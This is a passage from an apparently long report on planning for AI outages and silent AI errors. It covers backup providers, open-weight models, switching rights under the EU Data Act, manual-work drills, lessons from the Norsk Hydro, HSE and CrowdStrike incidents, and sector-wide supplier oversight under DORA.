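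Slow switching can cause more downtime than all of this. If each outage lasts two hours, 44 hours of downtime a year means 22 outages. If staff need half an hour to switch each time, they lose 11 hours a year, far more than the 13 minutes in the table. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, recommends more automatic failover, in which software makes the switch without waiting for a person.

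### Five kinds of backup

The table orders the backups from most to least closely tied to the main system. The entries are rough judgements, and the switching times assume that the organisation has prepared and tested the backup.

| Backup | Protects against | Quality lost | Upkeep | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | A fault in one model, or its withdrawal | Usually little | Low: test it, and replace it when the provider retires it | Seconds to minutes |
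| Second provider | An outage, withdrawal or collapse of the first provider | Usually little, but the mistakes differ | Moderate: a second contract, adapted instructions, regular tests | Seconds if automatic, otherwise minutes to hours |
| Open-weight model on one's own machines | Loss of all outside providers or of the internet | Moderate, and greater on small machines | High: hardware, security and someone who can run it | Minutes if it is already running, otherwise hours |
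| Conventional software | Any failure of AI, including mistakes that models share | Large wherever a case needs judgement | Moderate: update its rules and keep the licence | Minutes to hours |
| Paper | Loss of the computers themselves | Large in speed, smaller in accuracy if staff are skilled | Low: reprint forms and lists, and practise | Hours, plus time to enter the results later |

An older model would have been enough for many of Anthropic's customers on 12 June, when the US government's order affected only two models. An older model is a less dependable backup during an outage. On 5 June, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and the newer Opus 4.8 after 111. But Opus 4.5, the oldest of the five models involved, took the longest, 141 minutes. Login problems can stop a customer from reaching any model, and they were part of an outage on 28 April that lasted 78 minutes,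 according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026).

This pattern is unsurprising, because a provider's old and new models usually run on much of the same equipment. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. A customer can avoid some of the shared equipment by using the same model through another company's cloud. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests this to avoid the change in outputs that comes with switching models.

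A second provider removes more of the risk but creates more work. Its model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to adapt and test them, then test again whenever either provider changes its model. Thoughtworks considers the added complexity worthwhile only for some uses. For an office that can go two days without the system, a second contract and a yearly test of the backup may be enough, and automatic switching would be a poor use of money.

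A conventional software backup can be simple. Thoughtworks gives the example of falling back from AI search to ordinary keyword search. The benefits office has its old rule-based payment checker, which would catch a payment above the legal maximum but might miss a household whose circumstances make no sense. Someone must update the checker's rules whenever benefit rates change, because after two years without updates it will flag thousands of correct payments.

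The office could keep paper copies of application forms, current benefit rates and a weekly list of urgent cases in a locked cabinet. Caseworkers could use these to decide urgent claims, though slowly, but nobody could check 12,000 payments this way. The office might instead ask its bank to repeat last month's payments and correct the differences later, if the bank has already agreed to this and the law allows it.

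### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model on the office's own computers keeps working if its developer closes or a provider cancels the contract, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that they had lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months.

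Newer estimates show a longer lag for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and at about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions, even by accident. But open-weight models' scores on private tests can be too low, because testers often run the models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve them with faults. An office that rents an open-weight model from such a host could get the same faults, and would again depend on a provider.

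A lag of four to ten months matters little for work that AI already did well a year ago. If the claims system was good enough then, a current open-weight model may be good enough now. But a task that only the newest models can do may have no open-weight backup for half a year or more, so an organisation should arrange another fallback before handing it over.

These figures also describe the best open-weight models, the largest of which need expensive servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the frontier of AI within a year or less. A downloaded model falls further behind as newer models are released. If it is seven months behind when the office installs it, and the office replaces it once a year, it will be 19 months behind just before the replacement.

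### What switching requires

A program written for one provider's API usually needs changes before it can use another's. To avoid a rushed rewrite, the organisation can put a small piece of software between its programs and the providers to translate each request into the chosen provider's format. Staff can then switch providers by changing one setting. This software can also fail, so they need a way to bypass it. An office that buys a finished product should ask the supplier whether it can already change models and how long that takes.

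The organisation also needs its own copies of whatever the AI uses. An analyst told ITPro these can include instructions, settings, the documents the model searches, and the accounts and keys it uses to access other systems. Another analyst, Johnny Yu, said that as far as he knew, login credentials and the state of an unfinished conversation could not simply move to another model, so staff should regularly save intermediate results of long tasks outside the AI system.

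To find out whether a substitute is good enough, the organisation needs a test set of past cases with known answers and a pass mark chosen in advance. For the payment checker, the pass mark has to allow for staff time. The caseworkers have 150 hours in two days. Because the claims system relies on the same provider, they would also have to decide 40 urgent claims by hand, which would take about 100 hours at two and a half hours each. The remaining 50 hours would be enough to examine 600 flagged payments at five minutes each, so the substitute could flag at most 5% of the 12,000 payments.

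The manager could therefore test each substitute on 100 payments with known errors and 400 correct ones. She might require it to catch at least 80 of the errors and wrongly flag no more than 20 (5%) of the correct payments. A checker that caught 95 errors but wrongly flagged 80 correct payments would fail. In a real month, it would produce about 2,400 false alarms, or 200 hours of work. She would miss this problem if she compared only the number of errors each checker caught.

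The substitute must also handle the full workload. If an open-weight model on one machine takes 20 seconds per payment, checking them all will take 67 hours, so the office needs two machines to finish within 48. An outside provider could be overloaded if everyone switches to it at once. During one ChatGPT outage, however, its rivals saw only small increases in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*.

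Losing a large provider for months would be harder to absorb. If three providers had 40%, 30% and 30% of the demand and the largest failed, each of the others would have to serve two-thirds more. They may not have enough spare capacity, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An organisation can pay a provider to reserve capacity for it, or decide which functions will switch first. The benefits office would switch payments before interview summaries.

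The simplest way to test a backup is to remove the main model from a real workflow for a few hours. Ticong suggests that employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding their instructions or waiting for engineers. The organisation should also check the main model before switching back, because it may behave differently after the outage. After an attack, restoring the latest copy of the data could bring back whatever the attacker planted in it.

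### Contract terms and the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch away from their provider. Its definition of a data processing service is broad and probably covers most AI that runs on a provider's computers, although the Act does not mention AI models by name.

Under the Act, a contract cannot require more than two months' notice before a switch. The provider must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the switch and give the customer at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve data. Until 12 January 2027, it may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and after that date it may charge nothing. Providers may still charge penalties for ending a contract early.

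The customer can take the data it entered and the data it generated by using the service, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. The benefits office could therefore export its instructions and the model's past results, but not the model itself. For most software, the Act also doesn't guarantee that the new service will work as well as the old one.

These rules make lock-in less likely, but they help little in an emergency. The notice and transition periods together can last three months, or nine in a difficult case, while the office can wait only ten days for claims decisions. A bankrupt provider may also be unable to help anyone switch, as Los Angeles schools might have found when their chatbot's maker collapsed. The manager should therefore export her data every month rather than rely on her right to do so later. She can also ask for advance notice before the provider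 retires a model, and for permission to run a substitute alongside the main system. Refunds for downtime are welcome, but they don't help the office decide claims.

### Why a backup still needs skilled people

An outage produces an error message, which can trigger software to switch providers. If the AI system gives wrong output without an error message, someone has to notice the mistake before a backup can help.

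The office could have a second model decide the same claims, then compare the two sets of answers. This works less well if both models make the same mistakes, which they may well do, because developers train their models on much of the same text and some train them partly on other models' output. An open-weight model trained on a competitor's answers could run on the office's own computers and still repeat the competitor's errors.

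Suppose each model wrongly approves or rejects 16 of the 400 weekly claims, or 4%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim less than once a week, and their other errors will show up as about 31 disagreements. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong about eight claims a week, and they will disagree on only about 16. The office would see about half as many disagreements and might conclude its system had improved, although it was missing over ten times as many errors.

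Comparing the two models won't reveal the eight claims on which they agree and are wrong. The office can find such errors with its monthly test on old claims, or by having caseworkers decide a random sample without AI. It also needs caseworkers to settle the 16 claims on which the models disagree, since neither model can be relied on to settle them. At two and a half hours each, this takes 40 hours a week, roughly one caseworker's time. The half-day practice floor would have caseworkers decide 15 claims a week without AI, so if they decide these 16 before seeing either model's answer, the work can also provide much of the practice they need.

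## Writing and rehearsing a plan for working without AI

Skilled staff and backup software help in an outage only if somebody decides in time to use them. A written plan can set out in advance when to do so, how people will work without the AI and how they will bring it back. Organisations have published very little about working without AI, so the best evidence comes from some that lost most or all of their computer systems.

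### What happened when organisations lost their computers

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked the files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups. Staff worked with pen and paper in the first days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), an article for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. Some plants switched to manual procedures, and retired employees who knew the old paper system came back to help. Executives wrote warnings by hand, photographed them and texted the pictures to managers, who had local shops print them as signs.

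Hydro reported no safety incidents on the first day, and most of the company kept producing at close to its normal rate. The division that makes extruded products suffered most. A week after the attack it was running at 70–80%, according to Hydro (2019), which put the cost of that week at NOK 300–350 million. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) reports that three of the division's units had reached 80–85%, but the fourth was at 40–50%, up from 20% the day before. By early April the division was close to normal but still using many workarounds, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5*. Hydro estimated the total cost at about NOK 800 million.

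Ireland's public health service, the HSE, took much longer to recover. After a ransomware attack on 14 May 2021, the HSE switched off all its computer systems. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. They kept notes on paper, sent runners with samples and test results, and tracked beds on whiteboards. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy. A review for the HSE by the consultancy PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), mentions a surgeon who asked for the whereabouts of a patient who had already had the operation.

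The attackers released the key to unlock the files after six days, but only about half of the HSE's applications were working again after a month, and the recovery took more than four months. PwC found that services that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped to carry on. Some staff elsewhere had never worked on paper and risked missing information in the unfamiliar format.

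Studies of single hospitals show which work suffers when computers fail. *When all computers shut down* describes a teaching hospital where a cyberattack disabled every system. The numbers of births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits stayed roughly steady, but surgery and emergency visits fell sharply in the first week. Even a shorter outage can cause mistakes. In *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) checked the charts of 47 patients in a London hospital whose prescriptions had moved to paper during an unplanned outage. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

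An AI outage would usually be less disruptive than these events, because people would still have their records, email and phones. In other ways it could be worse. The Irish doctors had lost their records but still knew how to treat patients, whereas an organisation that has left its decisions to AI may no longer have people who can make them. Hydro could call on retired staff who remembered the old way of working, but in twenty years there may be nobody like them. A ransomware attack is also obvious, whereas a fault in an AI system may go unnoticed.

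### When to switch the AI off, and who decides

A 2026 proposal for chemical plants shows in more detail what a plan for working without AI could contain. Its example is a distillation column where AI recommends the operating settings and sorts the alarms, while a separate safety system can shut the column down without the AI. The plant would have to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, and that operators can bring the column under stable manual control within 30 minutes. The proposal illustrates this with a hypothetical exercise.

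Under the proposal, operators switch the AI off, or treat its output only as advice, if it loses its sensor data, if it makes the column swing between extremes, or if the column approaches the limits at which the safety system would act. They may also do so if the AI's recommendations don't fit what they see or if security staff suspect tampering. Letting operators act on their own doubts is sensible, since a silent error may not match any trigger written down beforehand.

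The benefits office needs a numerical trigger for switching to manual work, because a wrong decision on a claim looks much like a right one. The manager planned to test her system on 50 old claims a month and switch after more than three mistakes. If the system normally gets 4% of claims wrong, she would switch unnecessarily about one month in seven. She would also miss a doubling of the error rate more than four times in ten. If she tested 200 old claims a month and switched after more than 12 mistakes, she would switch unnecessarily only about one month in 17 and detect a doubling about four times in five. The AI can decide the extra claims quickly, so most of the added work is collecting old claims with reliable answers.

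A warning helps only if someone acts on it. According to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), Beaumont Hospital in Dublin alerted the HSE to malicious activity two days before the ransomware struck. PwC found that the HSE had several such warnings but did not open an investigation. One hospital and the Department of Health did act, and prevented an attack on their own networks.

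In the chemical plant, the console operator may switch the AI off without asking anyone. The shift supervisor then decides how long it stays off and whether to shut the column down. Security staff investigate, but they can't overrule an urgent safety decision. Briggs reports that Hydro's IT staff acted with similar speed, shutting down the network before they fully understood the attack.

The HSE also disconnected its systems quickly, but PwC found no evidence that anyone had agreed beforehand who had the authority to do so. Some hospitals complained that the HSE had not considered how much they depended on those systems, and some later went against its guidance.

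More people can share this authority when using it by mistake would do little harm. An hour without AI barely disrupts the benefits office, so any caseworker could be allowed to stop the claims system. Stopping the payment check the day before payments go out is more serious, so the manager or a deputy, whichever answers first, should decide. Fewer people should be allowed to restart a system than to stop it, because restarting it too early can let the same errors through again.

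### Working in degraded mode

The plan should list what people would lose without the AI. The column's operators would keep their displays, alarms, emergency stops and written procedures. They would lose the recommended settings, the summary of safety margins and the sorting of alarms, so they need the normal settings and safe ranges on paper. Irish staff often couldn't read their recovery plans because nobody had printed them. The HSE also had no list ranking its clinical systems by importance, and it didn't formally prioritize the systems that patient care depended on until the eleventh day.

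Clinicians in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* suggested action cards, which hospitals already use for other major incidents. A card for a caseworker might give the manager's mobile number, the order for handling claims, and the location of the paper forms.

People who check work also have to decide how suspicious to be. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best automated checker catches 21.5% of errors at the start of an outage if its staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work. It catches 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20%, because they then hold back anything that looks even slightly doubtful.

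Suppose staff check 1,000 decisions, of which 40 are wrong. At the higher false-alarm rate they would catch about 20 of the errors instead of nine, but they would hold back 192 sound decisions instead of 48. Each extra error they catch delays about 12 sound decisions. A benefits office might reject the higher rate if it meant 12 households would have to wait for their rent. A company checking software updates that could wait a week should probably accept it. Someone must also examine all the decisions held back, 212 instead of 57.

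An organisation that plans for more false alarms can manage with less skill in reserve. In the same model, catching 90% of errors takes about half as much skill at a 20% false-alarm rate as at 5%. But Gan and Gan did not calculate how such a plan would change an organisation's training. The organisation might train less and end up no better prepared than before.

The plan must provide enough staff for the whole outage. If running the column by hand takes two operators at a time, and nobody works more than one 12-hour shift a day, the plant needs at least four qualified operators for the 72 hours, even if nobody is ill or on holiday. The reserve formula shows how much more skill the plant would need if the outage lasted longer than it takes to train others.

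Seventy-two hours is long enough to reveal problems with shift changes and tiredness, but an outage may last longer. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a Swedish county that lost its record system for several days without knowing when it would return. In Ireland, many people at first expected the disruption to last days or weeks. A manager should therefore draw up a rota on the first day instead of asking everyone to stay late until the AI is back.

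The 30-minute limit covers the time from switching the AI off until operators can keep the column within its operating limits unaided. In the hypothetical exercise, the operators expect this to take 15 to 30 minutes but realise it could take considerably longer, because newer operators don't know the normal settings and neighbouring units are no longer coordinated. If they run out of time, they can still shut the column down, so missing the target would normally lead to lost production rather than deaths. The benefits office can take longer to settle into manual work, since it can tolerate an outage of ten days. Stable manual work there could mean deciding urgent claims as fast as they arrive, at 20 a day.

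### Bringing the AI back

Under the chemical plant proposal, staff find out why the AI failed and check its data and model before they use it again. When it returns, it only gives advice at first. Operators keep running the column by hand and compare their choices with the AI's recommendations, while managers monitor whether the operators can still disagree with it and be right.

The benefits office could do this by having caseworkers decide each claim before they see the AI's answer. But this is as slow as working without AI. The office would decide only 150 claims a week and fall another 250 behind. After a one-week outage, comparing 200 live claims would take about nine more days and bring the backlog to about 580, which is above the 500 at which the manager expects households to start missing their rent.

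She therefore has to fit both the outage and the AI's return into the longest delay the office can accept. She could test the system on 200 old claims on the first day and then compare it with her staff on only 50 live ones, which would leave about 330 waiting. If a brief network fault caused the outage, a quick test on the old claims is probably enough. If the AI had been making errors that nobody noticed, she should take longer and accept that non-urgent claims will wait.

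Staff also have to enter work done by hand into the records. Irish hospitals gave some patients temporary record numbers and later had to match these to the patients' existing files. Some hospitals hired extra people to type in the paper notes. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* recommends a structured check of records after every outage and a named person who decides when work can go ahead. With AI, this check should happen before the system is allowed to make decisions again. If a caseworker has approved a claim on paper and nobody has entered it, the AI could approve it again.

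### Choosing a drill

The manager could rehearse the plan by talking it through in a meeting, or by switching off the AI with or without warning. The costs in the table are invented.

| Drill | Cost to the benefits office | Risk | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise: staff talk through an outage | Two hours each | Almost none | Missing decisions, contacts and documents |
| Announced switch-off for a day | About 50 fewer decided claims | Small, because staff can prepare | Working speed, faulty tools, gaps in skill |
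| Unannounced switch-off for a day | The same 50 claims, plus an observer's time | Higher, because mistakes could reach claimants | Whether people notice, who takes charge, and whether the newest staff can cope |

A table-top exercise is a good way to start. In the workshop, clinicians discussing failures of records and laboratory equipment recalled that the move to paper had been chaotic at night, when leadership and agreed procedures were lacking. A hospital can fix some of these problems without switching anything off. But participants can only say what they would do, and they may misjudge how long it would take.

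An announced switch-off measures this, although organisations tend to choose a quiet time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how one hospital with 1,936 inpatients turned off its information system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, and carrying one out took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average. This is useful, but we can infer little from 22 prescriptions at night about what would happen on a Monday morning. The benefits office could hold its drill on an ordinary working day and count it as two of the half-days of practice it already requires, so that the drill need not further reduce the number of claims it processes.

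An unannounced drill is the best test of the triggers. The manager could slip a few wrong AI decisions into the day's work and see whether anyone stops the system, removing the decisions before they reach a claimant. In a drill for a full switch-off, the AI can keep running with its output visible only to an observer, who can end the drill if staff are about to make a serious mistake. Hospitals and chemical plants should use a simulator for anything that could injure people.

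Real outages can serve as unannounced drills if somebody records what happens, and they can be frequent. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites an emergency department that lost access to its electronic records 12 times in 20 months, for 58 hours in total. Anthropic's outage of nearly six hours in June 2026 gave its customers a chance to see who noticed and what they did.

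No company or government seems to have published the results of a full drill without AI in 2025 or 2026. The Indian bank's monthly sessions without AI don't test whether its branches could keep working, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial measured doctors' skill but didn't test their hospitals' plans. There is therefore no direct evidence yet that such drills help organisations cope with a real loss of AI.

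### Pass criteria and plans that exist only on paper

The manager should set the pass criteria before the drill, or any result can look acceptable afterwards. The plant's two time limits below come from the proposal, and the other entries are suggestions.

| What to check | Chemical plant | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to switch off | The operator makes it without calling anyone | Whoever notices the trigger acts within the hour |
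| Stable manual work | Within 30 minutes | By the end of the first day |
| Endurance | 72 hours, including every shift change | A week, with all 100 urgent claims decided |
| Accuracy | The column stays within its limits | Staff catch the required share of planted errors |
| Return | Staff have logged every manual change | Every paper decision is in the records before the AI restarts |

A short drill covers too few cases to measure accuracy, so accuracy needs its own test. If caseworkers decide 20 claims in a day and make no mistakes, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Gan and Gan also warn against relying on an impressive demonstration with every resource available. The manager should therefore draw names from the rota instead of choosing her best people, and have them work without the tools that a real outage would disable.

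The HSE had adopted a business continuity policy in 2016 but lacked the plans to carry it out. It had listed cybersecurity as a high risk since 2019, yet PwC found no crisis management plan for an event that hit the HSE itself. It had never rehearsed losing its systems, and its emergency planners assumed that those systems would keep working. After earlier incidents, people had written down lessons but made no one responsible for acting on them.

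Staff can often tell when a plan isn't real. *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform* describes a survey at a Kenyan hospital, where 95.9% of respondents said they had received adequate training in using the electronic records. Only 27.2% thought there were procedures for continuing to treat patients when the records were down. The benefits manager could ask her caseworkers whether they have procedures for working without AI, and then ask each of them to find the paper forms. Other warning signs are a plan that names a deputy who has left, or one that has the same ten people deciding claims by hand and answering the phones.

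## Limiting failures that hit many organisations at once

An organisation's backup plan can pass every test in rehearsal and still fail when other organisations carry out the same plan on the same day. Its second AI provider may be everyone else's second provider too, or may run on the same cloud as the first. The agency that promised it temporary staff may have promised the same people to others. The towns that all planned to borrow a neighbour's caseworkers had a similar problem. A regulator, an industry body or a government should look for these overlaps.

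### Ten hospitals and twenty radiologists

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten hospitals use AI to read scans. Without it, each would need five extra radiologists to read all its scans, or two to read just the urgent ones. All ten plan to get them from the same agency, which has twenty radiologists. A drill at any one hospital would succeed, because the agency could send five people. But the agency can fully supply only four hospitals at once. If all ten lose their AI at the same time, they will ask for 50 radiologists and the agency will be 30 short.

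How often the agency runs short depends on whether the ten hospitals lose their AI independently. Suppose each loses it on 2% of days, or about seven days a year. If these losses are unrelated, five or more hospitals will lose AI on the same day about once in 3,700 years, leaving the agency short. If all ten lose AI together because they use the same provider, the agency will run short about seven days a year.

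Moving five hospitals to another provider isn't enough, because five hospitals still need 25 radiologists. No provider can serve more than four hospitals, so the group needs at least three providers.

The hospitals could instead postpone routine scans, which would cut the number of radiologists they need to 20, the same number the agency has. But if eight of the agency's radiologists already work at these hospitals, hiring them adds no staff. That leaves 12, which is eight too few even for urgent scans.

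A hospital can pay the agency for first call on its staff, but this only passes the shortage on to other hospitals. A regional health authority can do better by counting each radiologist once, setting an order of priority in advance (such as suspected strokes before broken wrists), and sending the available people where they are most needed.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-measured recent common-cause failure, which didn't involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines couldn't start up to receive the correction. Technicians had to go to them one by one and delete a file. Every customer needed technicians at the same time, as in the example of the agency radiologists.

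Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The damage was still extensive because CrowdStrike's main customers were large organisations with critical services. Parametrix, a company that models such losses for insurers, put the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of it. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other airlines recovered much sooner.

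Researchers at the University of California San Diego detected service disruptions that day at 759 US hospitals, about a third of those they examined. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether those hospitals used its software, so 759 is best read as an upper estimate of how many the software disrupted.

A backup computer with the same security software also crashed, whereas Apple and Linux machines kept working. An AI outage would probably be easier to end, because the provider can usually repair its service centrally. But AI providers also change their models for many customers at once, so a bad change could cause silent errors at all of them on the same day.

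Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. This takes few resources and works even when everyone has the same supplier. Two of the ten hospitals could likewise run each new version for a week before the others install it. If the model runs on the provider's computers, the hospitals would need a contract that lets them delay updates.

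### How financial regulators find and supervise shared suppliers

Finance has gone further than other sectors in dealing with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their IT contracts and make it available to supervisors. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used these registers to assess how important each provider was to the financial system, which critical functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities then gave the providers they considered critical a chance to respond.

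In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical under DORA. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms as well as the large cloud companies. Each provider has a lead overseer and a joint examination team, and the authorities planned their first full round of oversight for 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Joint Committee Of The European Supervisory Authorities*.

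An overseer can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. It can fine a provider for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If a provider rejects one, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to stop using the service, which is hard when the firms depend on it. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

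The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies that supply cloud and other technology services. Since 13 July 2026 they have had to manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), and banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

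A Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and warned in 2021 that the risk could grow without direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Oversight began nine years after the monitoring started. A sector that maps its suppliers only after it has come to depend on AI could be exposed for just as long.

Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). In CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (December 2026), the director of joint oversight under DORA says AI companies will probably meet the criteria in future, but gives no timetable. A bank that uses a model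 through a designated cloud may already benefit from the oversight of that cloud, but nobody supervises the model's developer on the bank's behalf.

EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. An outage of the euro area's central payment system and the blackout in Spain and Portugal produced many of the reports. A list of critical technology companies would not have covered either event, because central banks run the payment system themselves and a blackout can stop any supplier.

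### Exit plans and tests of a whole sector

DORA also requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must identify alternatives, plan the transition, and test and review the plan. Their contracts must cover continuity, the return of data and the right to terminate, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*.

An exit plan that works for one bank may fail when thirty use it at once, as the hospitals' plans did. On the standard form for the register, firms state whether they have an exit plan and whether they have identified an alternative provider, which they can name. A supervisor could count how many firms name the same one. If 20 of 30 banks do, the supervisor can ask that provider how much of their work it could take on in the first day, and tell some of the banks to plan for something else. An attacker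 could also use the completed registers to choose which supplier to hit, so supervisors have to guard them closely.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis, has applied the same concern to AI. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) proposed indicators for monitoring AI use in finance and examined the industry's reliance on a few AI suppliers. In draft guidance of June 2026, it proposed that firms using outside AI for important, high-risk work should account for this concentration in their continuity plans and exit strategies. They could arrange another AI provider or keep the ability to provide the service manually. The FSB also proposed that they "explore" joint exercises with AI providers.

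The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The final guidance strengthened the recommendations on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB can't compel anyone to follow the guidance, and a firm can "explore" an exercise without holding one.

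Two firms that use AI for different things can still be exposed to the same failure if they rely on the same provider. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research found this for banks and asset managers. A bank might use a model to score loans while an asset manager uses the same model to choose investments. A regulator who asked only whether lenders had a fallback for loan scoring would miss the connection. The regulator would find it by sorting the whole sector's functions by provider, as the benefits manager did for her own office.

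Officials and politicians have asked for tests of such failures. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, urged firms and technology providers in August 2026 to prepare for simultaneous disruption. In January the Treasury Committee had called for AI-specific stress tests. A stress test usually calculates whether banks have enough capital to survive a shock, which would reveal little about whether their staff could assess loans by hand.

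A UK industry group has added AI scenarios to the library that financial firms use for their exercises. In the one the FSB describes, an attacker uses AI to create false staff accounts and steal data. This tests how well a bank withstands an attack that uses AI, but a bank could pass and still be unable to operate without its own AI. To test dependence, a regulator could tell every firm to suppose that the same AI provider is unavailable for a week, ask each whom it would call for help, and add up the requests.

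Under DORA, the designated providers pay fees for their own oversight and presumably pass the cost on to customers. Firms also pay for the registers, tests and exit plans. A large bank can bear these costs more easily than a small one, and a hospital group would need a much shorter version of the requirements.

### Cash in Sweden and Norway

A society can also keep some services available through channels that use neither AI nor a computer network, of which cash is the most familiar. According to Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, Swedes use cash for about one shop purchase in ten. In Norway the share is only a few per cent. Both countries have nevertheless passed laws to keep cash available, partly for people who can't use digital payments and partly for emergencies.

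Sweden began by protecting access to cash. Since 2021 its largest banks have had to make sure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw it. A government brochure sent to every household in 2024 advised people to keep enough cash at home for a week. But Swedish shops could still refuse cash, and in December 2024 a government inquiry proposed requiring some businesses and public bodies to accept it.

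Since October 2024, customers in Norway have had the right to pay cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner in most staffed shops. Vending machines and unstaffed shops are exempt. The government estimated that about 600,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, were not comfortable with digital services.

Each cash payment becomes more expensive to handle as fewer people use cash. Suppose the vans, machines and counting staff for one district cost €100,000 a year. That is 50 cents per payment if people make 200,000 cash payments a year, but €5 if they make 20,000. Many of the people still using cash will be old or poor, and if they have to pay this, some will stop using cash, which raises the cost for the rest. If 5,000 households share the bill instead, each pays €20 a year. This is fairer, because all of them would need cash if the card system failed.

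Sharing the cost of cash doesn't ensure that people can use it when they need to. Shops that rarely see a banknote keep little change, and their cashiers forget how to balance a till. A few companies run most of the vans and cash machines, so a failure at one of them can disrupt the cash supply in many places at once. Cash machines also need electricity and a network, which is why the Swedish advice is to keep cash at home. The district could check all this by asking a sample of shops to take only cash for a morning.

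### Counters, telephone lines and the right to reach a person

Staffed counters and telephone lines cost far more per contact than a website. The UK government estimated in 2012 that an online transaction cost about a twentieth as much as one by telephone and a fiftieth as much as one in person. These figures are old, and they exaggerate the saving from moving services online, because people take their hardest problems to staff. Those who rely on counters and telephone lines include people with little money, poor eyesight or a weak grasp of the language, and anyone whose case doesn't fit a standard form.

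Saving money this way can provoke strong opposition. In March 2024 HMRC, the UK tax authority, announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year and send callers to its online services. It dropped the plan a day later.

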